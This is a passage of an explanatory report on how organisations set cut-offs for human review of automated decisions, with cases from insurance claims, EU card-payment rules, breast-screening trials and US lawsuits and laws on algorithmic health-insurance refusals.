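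Training a model with the handlers' decisions can change what it learns. Suppose handlers are excellent at judging hail damage, which accounts for most claims, but poor at judging wind damage. A simple model trained on all claims might do neither well. If its training includes the handlers' decisions, it can concentrate on wind damage and leave hail to them. A confidence rule added afterwards cannot achieve this, because the model has already used some of its limited capacity on hail.

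The method needs many past cases that record both a handler's decision and the right answer, and these records become outdated when staff change. It also leaves some mathematical problems unsolved. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), the early training methods are not guaranteed to find a perfect division of labour, even when the available models could achieve one. Later researchers have addressed this and extended the approach to several experts.

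More elaborate rules do not always beat Chow's. In the Columbia River experiment, Yu and colleagues compared Chow's rule with a model that estimated the risk of error from six kinds of signal. The model was slightly better at ranking cases by their risk of error, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.869, but its decisions cost 0.567 units a day against 0.416. The model had to recognise risks of around 1% after training on only 1,195 cases. Two adapted versions of learning to defer cost more than 1 unit a day, more than having a perfect expert review every case. Both versions kept the prediction model fixed and used a simulated expert, so they were not full versions of the method. Still, an insurer with a few thousand checked claims should probably start with calibrated scores and a simple cut-off.

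### Setting a limit on errors

An insurer that cannot agree on the cost of an error can set a maximum error rate instead. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) shows how to choose a cut-off that keeps the average loss on new cases below a chosen limit. The insurer tries different cut-offs on past cases and picks the least strict one that stays within the limit, after a small correction for the limited number of cases.

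Suppose the insurer has 999 past claims with known answers and wants at most 1% of all claims to be decided automatically and wrongly. It starts with a cut-off so high that every claim goes to a handler, then gradually lowers it. The correction adds one imaginary error and one imaginary claim, so the insurer must stop before (errors + 1)/1,000 exceeds 1%, which allows up to nine errors among the automatic claims. The 1% limit applies to all claims, so if only a fifth of them are automatic, up to 5% of those could be wrong.

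The guarantee holds only if new claims resemble the old ones and a stricter cut-off never increases the loss. An unusual storm could break the first condition. The guarantee also limits only the average loss, which can be low despite a few ruinous errors if most decisions are harmless. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends the method to limit the average loss in the worst cases, which is closer to the purpose of a law on high-risk AI.

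In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, Saka (2026) applied related methods to 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, where the system predicted whether the court had found a violation. The tuned version was right in 96.8% of the cases it decided alone, and its wrong automatic decisions made up only 0.5% of all cases. These figures imply that it decided only about one case in six alone. Always predicting a violation would have been right in 90% of the cases.

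Shen required a stronger guarantee: 95% confidence that the error rate among automatic answers was below a limit. With 200 test questions for each of 22 combinations of model and task, only three combinations met this standard for a limit of 20%, and none did for a limit of 10%. The models were small, and larger ones should do better. But the sample size was also part of the problem, since one of the three had an error rate of only 8% on new questions. A company with 200 checked cases may be unable to show that its system meets a limit, even when it does.

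### Does the formula put a price on rights?

The fixed harm, f, can include a wrongful refusal's effect on someone's dignity or right to equal treatment. One objection is that such harm has no price. If the insurer sets f at $500, it treats a violation of someone's rights as acceptable whenever preventing it would cost more than $500 plus the value of the claim. The insurer also chooses f without the homeowner's input and keeps the money it saves, even though the homeowner suffers the harm.

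The usual reply is that every cut-off implies such a price. With the numbers in the first example, a cut-off of $833 implies that f is zero, a cut-off of $333 implies that it is $500, and reviewing every claim implies that it is at least $833. A round figure such as $5,000 is harder to defend because, even if f is zero, it makes sense only if review removes no more than one error per 200 claims. An insurer that uses this cut-off but believes its reviewers remove more errors than that is undervaluing either the claims or the claimants.

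This reply is partly convincing, and it is a good reason to publish f along with the cut-off. But it does not show that the insurer should choose the price, or that every harm belongs in the same sum. Under a fixed limit, unlike a price, savings elsewhere cannot justify an exception. Lonkar's framework uses such limits for critical errors, so a high average score cannot make up for failing one. A limit still allows some errors, but a regulator can set it, and the insurer cannot relax it when handlers become expensive.

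Setting a very high f may do little to prevent discrimination. The formula multiplies f by p − q, the amount by which review lowers the share of claims decided wrongly. Reviewers can rarely see discrimination in a single file, so p − q may be close to zero for that kind of error. The insurer would do more good by spending the review money on comparing refusal rates between groups.

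## Cut-offs in use for insurance claims, card payments and breast screening

An organisation that cannot estimate every number in the expected-loss formula still has to set a cut-off. The insurer Allianz, EU lawmakers and a team of Swedish cancer researchers have each set one, and their reasons for choosing its level differed.

| | Spoiled-food claims | Online card payments | Breast screening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
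| Cut-off | AUD 500 | €100, €250 or €500 | A risk score of 10 out of 10 |
| What it determines | Which claims get fast handling by AI | Whether the customer must pass an extra identity check | Whether one or two radiologists read the image |
| Main justification | Nearly all claims fall below it | The payment company's measured fraud rate | A randomised trial |

### Spoiled food under AUD 500

In July 2025 Allianz launched Project Nemo in Australia, a group of AI agents that process claims for food spoiled in power cuts. Each agent is a program that does one part of the job. Home contents insurance typically covers this loss. Each claim is small, but storms that cut the power can bring in many at once, when handlers are already busy with badly damaged houses.

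Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, from November 2025, gives the example of a customer called Laura, who loses AUD 250 worth of food in a 20-hour power cut in Adelaide. She files her claim online, and seven agents deal with it:

1. The planner agent starts the process.
2. The cyber agent watches over data security.
3. The coverage agent checks that Laura's policy covers food spoiled because of severe weather.
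4. The weather agent confirms that there was a weather event matching the claim.
5. The fraud agent looks for signs of fraud.
6. The payout agent works out the amount.
7. The audit agent reviews the process and summarises the other agents' decisions for an employee, who decides whether to pay.

The final human review comes less than five minutes after Laura files her claim. The employee starts from a summary that one of the agents wrote. The summary is enough to spot an odd amount, but if the weather agent has looked up the wrong suburb, the summary will probably repeat the mistake, and the employee will find it only by checking the weather record.

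Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, from March 2026, reports that total processing time for claims under AUD 500 fell from around seven days to less than one. The AI agents need only minutes, so most of the remaining time is presumably spent waiting for an employee and for the money to arrive, and faster agents would shorten it very little.

The March article also explains that the cut-off is AUD 500 because 95% of claims are for that amount or less, so it leaves out only the unusual ones. This is a sensible way to decide where automation will save the most work, but the distribution of claims doesn't show how often the agents are wrong or how much harm a wrong decision does. If a review costs AUD 25, for example, leaving a claim for AUD 500 unreviewed makes sense only if review would prevent fewer than five errors per 100 claims.

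Allianz's accounts differ on whether it leaves such claims unreviewed. In November 2025 the company wrote that payout decisions are "never automated" and that a claims professional is always responsible. Insurance News' *AI trial provides blueprint for future, Allianz says* also reports that a human makes the final decision. The March 2026 article states that potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers, who are trained in how to challenge the AI's recommendations, but it does not repeat the promise that payout decisions are never automated.

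The two accounts are compatible if one employee confirms each payment and a more experienced one handles the rejections. Allianz may also have changed its practice, or may plan to. If a person still decides every payment, AUD 500 only determines which claims the agents prepare, and no claim skips review because it is small. If only rejections reach a person, AUD 500 has become a real cut-off for human review. The company's term "human-in-the-loop oversight" doesn't settle which is true, because the March article describes it as designated people who monitor the AI and can intervene, which in Baum and Laux's terms is a person *on* the loop.

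Allianz has published much more about speed than about accuracy. In November one of its executives said the system was cutting processing time by 80%, whereas Allianz Australia (2026) said in April that a pilot had the "potential" to cut it by about that much. None of these accounts gives the share of claims that the agents get wrong. The missing error rate would matter more if the company went ahead with its idea of using similar agents for travel delays, simple motor claims and property damage. Weather records can largely confirm that a storm hit Adelaide, but not whether the tiles on a roof were already loose, and a cut-off of AUD 500 chosen for groceries does not indicate what the cut-off for roofs should be.

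Allianz processes many German pet insurance claims without human review. Software reads the uploaded invoice, checks details such as the date and policy number, and compares them with the policy. If the system is uncertain, the claim goes to an employee. Fully automated processing accounted for 49.7% of claims in 2025, and customers with simple claims got their money within a few hours. The percentage counts claims rather than euros, so the automated claims probably account for less than half of the money. This routing catches a misread invoice only if the system is uncertain about it.

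### Card payments and the fraud rate behind each limit

Someone who buys a €180 coat online may have to confirm the purchase on their phone before the payment goes through. EU law calls this strong customer authentication. It requires at least two of three kinds of proof: something the customer knows, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and a physical feature, such as a fingerprint. This is not human review, because no employee looks at the payment, and it helps to establish only that the person paying is the account holder. It is relevant here because it takes time and effort on every payment, as human review does, and because companies must meet legal conditions to skip it.

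The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) allows a bank or other payment company to skip the check on a remote payment that poses a low risk. The amount has to be within a limit, and the company's own fraud rate must not exceed the maximum for that limit:

| Payments up to | Maximum fraud rate, cards | Maximum fraud rate, credit transfers |
| --- | --- | --- |
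| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The company must also give each payment a risk score, based partly on the customer's past spending, and analyse the payment in real time. If it finds malware, an abnormal location or one of four other warning signs, it cannot use the exemption, however small the amount.

The company calculates its fraud rate by dividing the value of its fraudulent remote payments over 90 days by the value of all its remote payments of the same type. Suppose it handles €200 million in card payments in that time, of which €100,000 is fraudulent. Its rate is 0.05%, so it can skip the check on low-risk payments up to €250. To raise the limit to €500, it would have to bring fraud down to €20,000.

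For cards, the €500 limit is by far the hardest to qualify for. If fraud occurred at the maximum rate allowed for cards at each limit, the expected loss would be 13 cents on a €100 payment, 15 cents on €250 and only 5 cents on €500. Keeping the expected loss at 15 cents would allow a fraud rate of 0.03% at €500, three times the actual maximum.

A company whose fraud rate goes over the maximum must tell the authorities immediately and explain how it will bring the rate down. After two consecutive quarters over the maximum, it loses the exemption for that range of amounts. The company in the example would lose the €250 limit if fraud stayed above €120,000 a quarter, but it could keep the €100 limit. It could return to the higher limit after one quarter at or below the maximum, once it had given the authorities evidence of this. Auditors must examine the method and the reported rates at least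 once a year, and an outside auditor must do so in the first year and at least every three years after that.

This seems a much better basis for a cut-off than the distribution of claims, because the limit goes up only when errors go down. A regulator could set similar limits for insurance, for example by letting an insurer pay claims automatically up to €500 if auditors found that no more than 3% of its decisions were wrong, and up to €2,000 if no more than 1% were.

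Two features of card fraud would be hard to reproduce in insurance, however. Cardholders can see a strange payment on their statement, and they have good reason to report it. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) explains that a bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day unless it suspects the customer of fraud. An insurer would need random audits to find its overpayments. Because of the refund rule, a bank that skips too many checks also pays for many of the resulting errors itself, whereas the homeowner bears the loss when an insurer wrongly refuses a claim.

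The fraud rate also has a weakness, because it covers all of a company's payments of one type, including those that went through the extra check. Suppose the company exempts €20 million of its €200 million in payments, and 0.3% of that is fraudulent, compared with 0.02% of the rest. Total fraud is €96,000, or 0.048%, so the company keeps its €250 limit even though fraud is fifteen times as common among the payments it exempts. Companies must record fraud separately for each exemption every quarter, and the authorities can ask for those figures. Making the exemption depend on them would be safer.

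The extra check can also fail if a customer believes that a fraudster is calling from their bank and confirms the payment, much as human review fails when a trusting claims handler approves a wrong proposal. Under a new EU Payment Services Regulation, banks would have to refund consumers tricked by fraudsters posing as their bank, unless the bank had objective reasons to suspect the customer of fraud or gross negligence.

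That regulation is not yet law. EU governments adopted their position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026), and a parliamentary committee approved the text on 1 December. The final vote is due on 14 December, and most of the rules would apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force. The compromise text (Council of the EU, 2026) still allows exemptions for low-risk payments but sets no new amounts or fraud rates for them. It leaves the detailed conditions to the European Banking Authority, which would have a year to draft them. The law firm A&L Goodbody expects the new standards to adjust the exemptions. The 2018 figures remain in force until then.

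### Which mammograms need a second radiologist

In Sweden's breast-screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether a risk score could show which mammograms need both readers. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers without AI.

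In the AI group, a commercial system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer and helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings. One radiologist read each image that scored 1 to 9, and two read each image that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The cut-off therefore determined only whether a second radiologist read the image.

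The researchers built in an early safety check to make sure that detection had not dropped. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that after the first 80,033 women, screening had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, and the rate of false alarms was 1.5% in both groups. The difference in cancers fell just short of statistical significance.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives the detection figures for the full trial and a 44.2% reduction in screen-reading work. If work means the number of readings, only about one mammogram in nine went to a second radiologist. The table combines these figures with the final results from Gommers and colleagues.

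| Result | With the AI score | Two readers, no AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. This was the right choice because a method can detect more cancers at screening partly by finding some that would never have caused harm, whereas interval cancers are those that screening missed or that grew quickly afterwards. If the extra detection prevents dangerous misses, the number of interval cancers should eventually fall.

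Their rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the margin of error runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial did not show a reduction. AusDoc's headline overstates the result, as does the headline on Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, which refers to fewer missed cancers. The trial aimed only to rule out an increase of more than 20%, which it narrowly did. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, also describes the reduction as nonsignificant.

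The share of cancers found at screening rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant increase, but mostly because screening found more cancers rather than because there were fewer interval cancers. The two kinds together came to about 8.0 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.8 in the other, although random assignment should have made the groups nearly equal. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused symptoms. The expert panel is optimistic on this point because most of them were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. There were 75 invasive interval cancers in the AI group and 89 in the other, an encouraging difference but too small to be conclusive.

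Even on a cautious reading, radiologists did far less work and the results were no worse by the trial's own standard. Few cut-offs have evidence this good. However, the trial tested the routing and the detection support together, so its results don't show the effect of each, and it did not compare a cut-off of 10 with 9 or 8. Other ways of dividing the work may do as well. In ScreenTrustCAD, another trial covered by *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, AI replaced one of the two radiologists on every image, and cancer detection was no worse.

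The evidence also comes from only one version of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on past mammograms. The older version gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. For interval cancers, the share hardly changed (45.0% and 44.5%), so with either version more than half of them would not have gone to a second reader under the MASAI rule. The meaning of a score of 10 therefore changes slightly after an update, even if the update is an improvement. A clinic that installs one should check how many images now go to a second reader and which cancers do not.

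An insurer could run a trial of this kind on claims just below its cut-off by randomly sending half of them to a handler and letting the system settle the rest. Independent assessors would check both groups without knowing whether a handler or the system had settled each claim. The trial could be much smaller than MASAI, which needed so many women because interval cancers are rare. About 1,900 claims in each group would usually be enough to tell an error rate of 4% from one of 6%.

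### A small sum can be a large loss

Unlike the risk score in MASAI, which reflects something about the patient, a value limit reflects only the amount of money, and the same amount can matter much more to some people than to others. Laura's AUD 250 is an annoyance to a household with an income of AUD 4,000 a fortnight, but it is nearly a third of the income of a household that lives on AUD 800. In the expected-loss formula, the fixed harm from a wrongful refusal is much greater for the poorer household, so review would be worth its cost at a much lower value.

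Lowering the limit for everyone could easily backfire, though, because people with little money suffer from delay as well as from refusal, and a week is a long time to wait for the money to replace a fridge full of food. They are best served by a system that quickly pays the claims it would accept and refers the ones it would refuse to a person. If Allianz escalates potential rejections whatever the amount, it already does the second of these, which is the more important.

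An insurer could also set a lower limit for poorer customers, but it would have to collect financial information from people who only want to replace their groceries. It would be simpler to ask on the claim form whether a refusal or delay would leave the customer unable to pay for essentials, and to put the claims of those who answer yes at the front of a handler's queue. Some people would falsely answer yes, which would lead to unnecessary reviews. Allianz promises its pet-insurance customers that they can always reach a human, which is useful but favours people who are confident enough to insist.

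### Claims that fit under the line

People who know the cut-off can keep their claims below it. If an insurer automatically pays claims below €5,000, a roofer can quote €4,950 for a job worth €4,000. A homeowner with €9,000 of damage can send in one claim for the tiles and another for the gutters. Overcharging is fraud, but a homeowner may split a claim innocently, for example by not noticing the broken gutters until it next rains.

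EU payment rules deal with splitting by keeping a running total or count. Under a separate exemption for very small amounts, a company can skip the extra check on online payments of up to €30 until the payments since the last check exceed either €100 in total or five in number, whichever limit the company chooses. The count is looser, because five payments of €30 come to €150. For contactless payments in shops, the figures are €50, €150 and five. A thief with a stolen card can therefore make only a few small purchases before the check stops them.

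An insurer can likewise apply its limit to the total a customer claims after one storm, which would send the €9,000 of damage to a handler. This would not catch a roofer who quotes €4,950 to forty different homeowners and collects €198,000. To catch that, the insurer also has to keep totals for each contractor and each bank account.

Counting the claims just above and just below a cut-off can also reveal the problem. If 300 claims fall between €4,500 and €5,000 and only 90 between €5,000 and €5,500, some of the 300 have probably been adjusted to stay under €5,000. But a cluster can also have a harmless explanation. For example, if a policy covers spoiled food only up to AUD 500, many people will claim exactly that amount.

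If the limit were secret, contractors would soon work it out, and customers and regulators could not challenge it without knowing what it was. The payment rules show that secrecy is unnecessary. Anyone can look up the €250 limit, but a payment under it may still face the extra check, because the company also scores the payment for risk. Under the new regulation, a company would keep the right to demand that check even where an exemption applies. An insurer that reviews a random share of small claims creates the same uncertainty for anyone thinking of inflating a bill.

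Fraudsters may also try to get the limit raised. The new payment rules would let customers set their own maximum for each payment or period. If a customer raised it by phone or app, the higher limit would take effect only after a delay, four hours by default, so a fraudster on the phone could not talk them into raising it and then empty the account straight away. An insurer could protect its routing rule similarly, by requiring a second manager to approve any increase in the limit and waiting a day before applying it. Otherwise, a manager facing a backlog after a storm can raise the limit from €5,000 to €10,000 in a minute.

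### Small errors in large numbers

A limit on each decision does not protect against a small error repeated thousands of times, as Robodebt showed. If Nemo's weather agent places a storm in the wrong valley and the system proposes refusing 2,000 claims of AUD 250, customers would lose AUD 500,000, although each claim is far below the limit. Sending every refusal to a handler may not help much either, because each file contains the same plausible statement that there was no storm. The mistake is obvious only when somebody compares files and sees that the refusal rate is 90% in one valley and 5% in the next.

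Allianz's dashboards compare the AI's outputs with the actual outcomes of claims so that managers can detect deviations early. This is the right kind of remedy, but it needs outcomes that don't simply follow from the AI's output. If employees approve whatever the AI proposes, output and outcome will match even when both are wrong. Successful complaints and independent reassessments are better evidence of whether the AI was right.

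It also matters whether an organisation counts errors or adds up their value. Consult Hyperion (2017), a payments consultancy, pointed out that a company could have many small fraudulent transactions and still qualify for the payment exemption, because the fraud rate is based on value. Frauds totalling €100,000 could be 5,000 of €20 or 200 of €500, but the small ones affect up to 25 times as many people. The new regulation would partly correct this by requiring companies to report both the number and the value of the fraudulent payments they refunded, and of the refunds they refused. An insurer should track both the number and the value of its errors from the start.

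A stopping rule used for card payments can also be too slow for insurance claims. A payment company can exceed its maximum fraud rate for two quarters before it loses an exemption, although it has to alert the authorities at the first breach. That may be reasonable for card fraud, which goes on all year. But a claims system can do most of its damage in the week after a storm, so the insurer needs a stopping rule that works within days.

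An insurer could limit automatic decisions in total as well as claim by claim. For example, the system could pause after every 500 automatic decisions from the same storm until a handler had checked a random fifty of them against the original evidence. If a fault affects 5% of the decisions, a sample of fifty has a 92% chance of including at least one affected decision. If it affects 1%, the chance is about 39%, and the insurer would probably need several rounds of checks to find it.

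## Rules that send refusals to a person

An insurer can also let the system approve claims on its own but allow only a person to refuse them. If the system proposes paying the €4,000 roof claim, the insurer pays it in full. If it proposes refusing the claim, or paying only €2,500, a handler decides, whatever the amount or the score. Canada's visitor-visa system works roughly this way, and Allianz passes potential rejections to experienced handlers. Several American states now require something similar for health insurance.

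The rule requires few reviews because most claims succeed. If the system proposes refusing 6,000 of 100,000 claims, handlers read only those 6,000 files and still have the chance to stop every wrongful refusal.

### Why refusals get more protection than approvals

The case for the rule has three premises: a wrongful refusal harms the applicant more than a wrongful approval harms the institution, few people appeal, and the institution already has a motive to catch overpayments.

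In most insurance, a wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong approval. An insurer that wrongly pays for a €30,000 operation can spread the loss over all its customers, but a patient it wrongly refuses may go without treatment. This is less true where an approval can hurt someone. Unnecessary back surgery exposes the patient to the risks of an operation, and a wrongly granted gun licence endangers other people. Approvals that carry such risks need human review too.

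The best figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare, the US public health insurance mainly for people over 65. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, reports that these insurers made nearly 50 million decisions on requests for advance approval in 2023 and refused 3.2 million. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. So about ten of every 100 refusals were reversed on appeal, and about 88 were never challenged. The figures cover all refusals, whether or not an algorithm played a part.

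The share of unchallenged refusals that were wrong is probably below 80%, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal and some appeals succeed because the doctor sends in a missing document. But even if only one in ten of the unchallenged refusals was wrong, that would be about 280,000 wrongful refusals in a year, nearly as many as the roughly 307,000 that appeals reversed. The premise that few people appeal therefore seems solid, and it is the strongest reason for having a person review a refusal before it is issued rather than afterward.

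An insurer's motive to refuse claims depends on whose money is at stake. Many large American employers pay their staff's medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to process the claims. Kraft Heinz (2023) said in a lawsuit against one such insurer, Aetna, that it had delegated these decisions because its health plans lacked the expertise to evaluate claims. According to *Kraft Panel Sues Aetna for Health Plan Missteps, Claims Data* (Wille, 2023), the company accused Aetna of automatically approving false and improper claims, including thousands of duplicates, without human review. It also alleged that Aetna aimed most of its fraud detection at plans where Aetna itself bore the cost. *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth* (Emerson, 2026) reported in October 2026 that six employers had filed a new suit over similar allegations. Even if some of these allegations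 are false, an insurer has less reason to catch overpayments when someone else pays.

An insurer that pays with its own money has the opposite problem, because wanting to avoid overpaying also gives it a reason to refuse too much. At the 2023 rates, appeals overturn about 10 of every 100 refusals, and the insurer keeps the savings from the other 90.

### Cigna's bulk refusals

In July 2023 patients sued the health insurer Cigna over a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It checks whether the treatment on a claim matches the patient's diagnosis, and Cigna's doctors then signed off refusals in bulk. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports about 300,000 refusals in two months of 2022, at an alleged average of 1.2 seconds each. One medical director allegedly refused 60,000 claims in a single month, which would take 20 hours at that average.

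ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, had described the practice earlier that year and reported that Cigna also chose which procedures the system would check. That choice probably mattered more than anything the doctors did, because adding a test to the list could produce thousands of refusals that nobody would read.

Cigna replied that PxDx is "a simple tool to accelerate physician payments", according to *Lawsuit alleges UnitedHealth used AI to wrongfully deny claims* in Becker's ASC. That could be true and still not answer the complaint, since a system that quickly pays matching claims can also quickly refuse the rest. Potter reports that the case was still going in September 2026.

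A rule that only a doctor may refuse would not have stopped the refusals at Cigna, because a doctor signed off on them. The patients say the refusals lacked an individual review, which California law already required before AI became an issue. The suit therefore also raises the question of whether an algorithm can carry out that review.

### UnitedHealth and the predicted length of stay

The November 2023 suit against UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital. Potter explains that it compares each patient with a database of about six million others. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

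NaviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that built the tool, set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the tool predicted. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. Under such a target, a reviewer may be officially allowed to disagree with the prediction but afraid to do so.

The suit also alleges that patients appealed only about 0.2% of refusals and won about 90% of those appeals. For every 10,000 refusals, that would mean about 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with very little evidence about whether the other 9,980 were correct. The 90% is therefore not the tool's error rate, though people often quote it as one.

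A federal judge dismissed several of the claims because federal law pre-empts them, but allowed the breach of contract claims to proceed. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), UnitedHealth's policy documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The dispute is now about whether the company followed those documents. An insurer that promises customers a human decision can evidently be sued over that promise, even where no AI law applies.

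The same order, from March 2026, required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the tool works, whether it was designed to replace doctors' decisions, who oversaw it and what incentives the staff had, but let the company withhold the source code. The order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and the tool in 2019. That is suspicious, but naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures as well as its software, so the increase can't be attributed to the tool alone.

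NaviHealth has said that nobody uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions. In UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, the company denies nearly all the allegations but admits that appeals were made on Lokken's behalf and that it did not cover his care after the refusal.

In the most recent ruling, on 1 September 2026, the court let UnitedHealth amend its answer and asked both sides to propose new deadlines (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). Under the timetable set in May, the case was expected to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, but it may now take longer. No court has yet decided whether the tool made the decisions.

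### What American law requires of the reviewer

California, Texas and Arizona passed laws on medical refusals in 2024 and 2025, and all three now apply. Federal rules cover Medicare.

| Rule | Limit on the machine | The person's task | Start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 1120 | May not deny, delay or modify care | A competent clinician considers the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and individual circumstances | January 2025 |
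| Texas, SB 815 | May not make a refusal "wholly or partly" | Not described in the act | Plans issued or renewed from January 2026 |
| Arizona, HB 2175 | None stated | A medical director reviews each refusal individually and uses independent judgement | July 2026 |
| Medicare Advantage | May not refuse without expert review | A professional with relevant expertise reviews each refusal before the insurer issues it | Current rule from January 2024 |
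| WISeR, traditional Medicare | May not refuse without clinical review | A licensed clinician reviews each refusal | January 2026, six states |

*California SB 1120* (2024) is the most detailed of these rules. An insurer's ordinary staff may approve a request, but only a doctor or other competent health professional may refuse or reduce it on medical grounds. The software must take account of the patient's own history and may not rely solely on group data, which is close to what critics say nH Predict does. The refusal must give clinical reasons, and the letter to the patient's doctor must name the professional responsible and include a direct telephone number.

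Sponsors in the other two states began with stricter bills. In Texas, *S.B. No. 815*, by Schwertner and Cook, would originally have barred insurers' reviewers from using an automated system even to suggest a refusal or help make one. The final text, the Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to the use of certain automated systems*, prohibits only using a system to make a refusal, wholly or partly, and allows its use for administrative support and fraud detection. It is unclear whether a strong recommendation from the system counts as partly making the refusal. Under a narrow reading, an insurer could keep using the system to recommend refusals as long as a doctor agreed with them.

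An early version of the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) banned the use of AI to deny a claim. The enacted law instead forbids the medical director to rely solely on recommendations from any other source, and doesn't mention AI. This may be the better approach, because an insurer cannot escape the law by arguing that its software isn't AI. The law also applies when the medical director copies a junior colleague's recommendation.

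All three laws cover refusals based on medical necessity. They may not cover refusals made because the policy excludes a treatment or the paperwork came in late. The distinction makes sense to the extent that doctors have no special skill in reading contracts, but a patient who is refused because the insurer misread the contract also goes without treatment.

The state laws also leave many patients unprotected. Federal law largely overrides state rules for Medicare Advantage, so a law like California's would probably not have helped Gene Lokken. A federal statute on employee benefits also generally exempts employers' self-funded health plans from state insurance law. Federal rules partly fill the gap for Medicare Advantage patients by requiring insurers to consider each patient individually. In February 2024, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, told insurers that an algorithm would not comply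 if it based decisions on a larger data set instead of the patient's own history.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so insurers still have to follow all three laws unless a court or Congress intervenes. Arizona's law looks least exposed to a challenge because it does not single out AI.

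### Germany's exception for insurers

German law creates a similar asymmetry by permitting automatic approvals. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, but section 37 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, in force since May 2018, lets an insurer use a machine to decide a claim if the decision gives the claimant everything they asked for. This exception is most useful when someone claims from another driver's insurer, because the two have no contract with each other and the insurer cannot rely on the GDPR's exception for contracts.

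A health insurer may also let a machine refuse or reduce a payment when applying a binding scale of medical fees. The insurer must tell the patient, no later than when it refuses, that they can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. This is weaker than the American rules because a person gets involved only if the patient asks, although applying a fee scale requires less judgment.

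Under section 37, a German insurer could automatically pay the homeowner's full €4,000 claim for the roof, but not just €2,500, because paying less would refuse part of the claim. To automate a partial payment, the insurer would need another exception, probably the one for contracts, and the homeowner could still ask for a person to review the decision.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

WISeR, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, applies the asymmetry on a large scale, but the way it pays the reviewing companies works against it. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required doctors to get approval in advance. Since 1 January 2026, doctors in six states have needed it for services such as steroid injections in the spine and nerve stimulators. Private technology companies handle the requests, and CMS invited them to use AI, according to Hanson's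 *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. CMS's *WISeR payment methodology* requires an appropriately licensed clinician to medically review every refusal.

The companies earn a share of the savings, which CMS calculates from requests that did not lead to a paid claim. They lose the payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. If patients appealed and won as rarely as they do in Medicare Advantage, a company would lose its payment on about ten refusals in 100. CMS's audits are therefore a more important check than appeals. The National Law Review notes that the audits affect quality scores, and that CMS can impose financial penalties for inaccurate decisions or remove a company from the programme.

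The case for WISeR is that traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, which gives them a reason to order too many. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports that in the first six months, use of steroid injections fell by about 15% and use of the other targeted services by about 20%, compared with states outside the pilot. Use of untargeted services did not change significantly, so the programme very probably caused the fall. But the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* acknowledges that the study could not determine whether patients had needed the care they went without.

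Some of the fall may come from doctors who stopped asking because the process was too much trouble. Those cases produce no refusal for a clinician to review. Delay has the same effect. In February, CMS told the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some after 23 days, although it was supposed to decide within three. Hanson also cites a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State, where procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to win approval.

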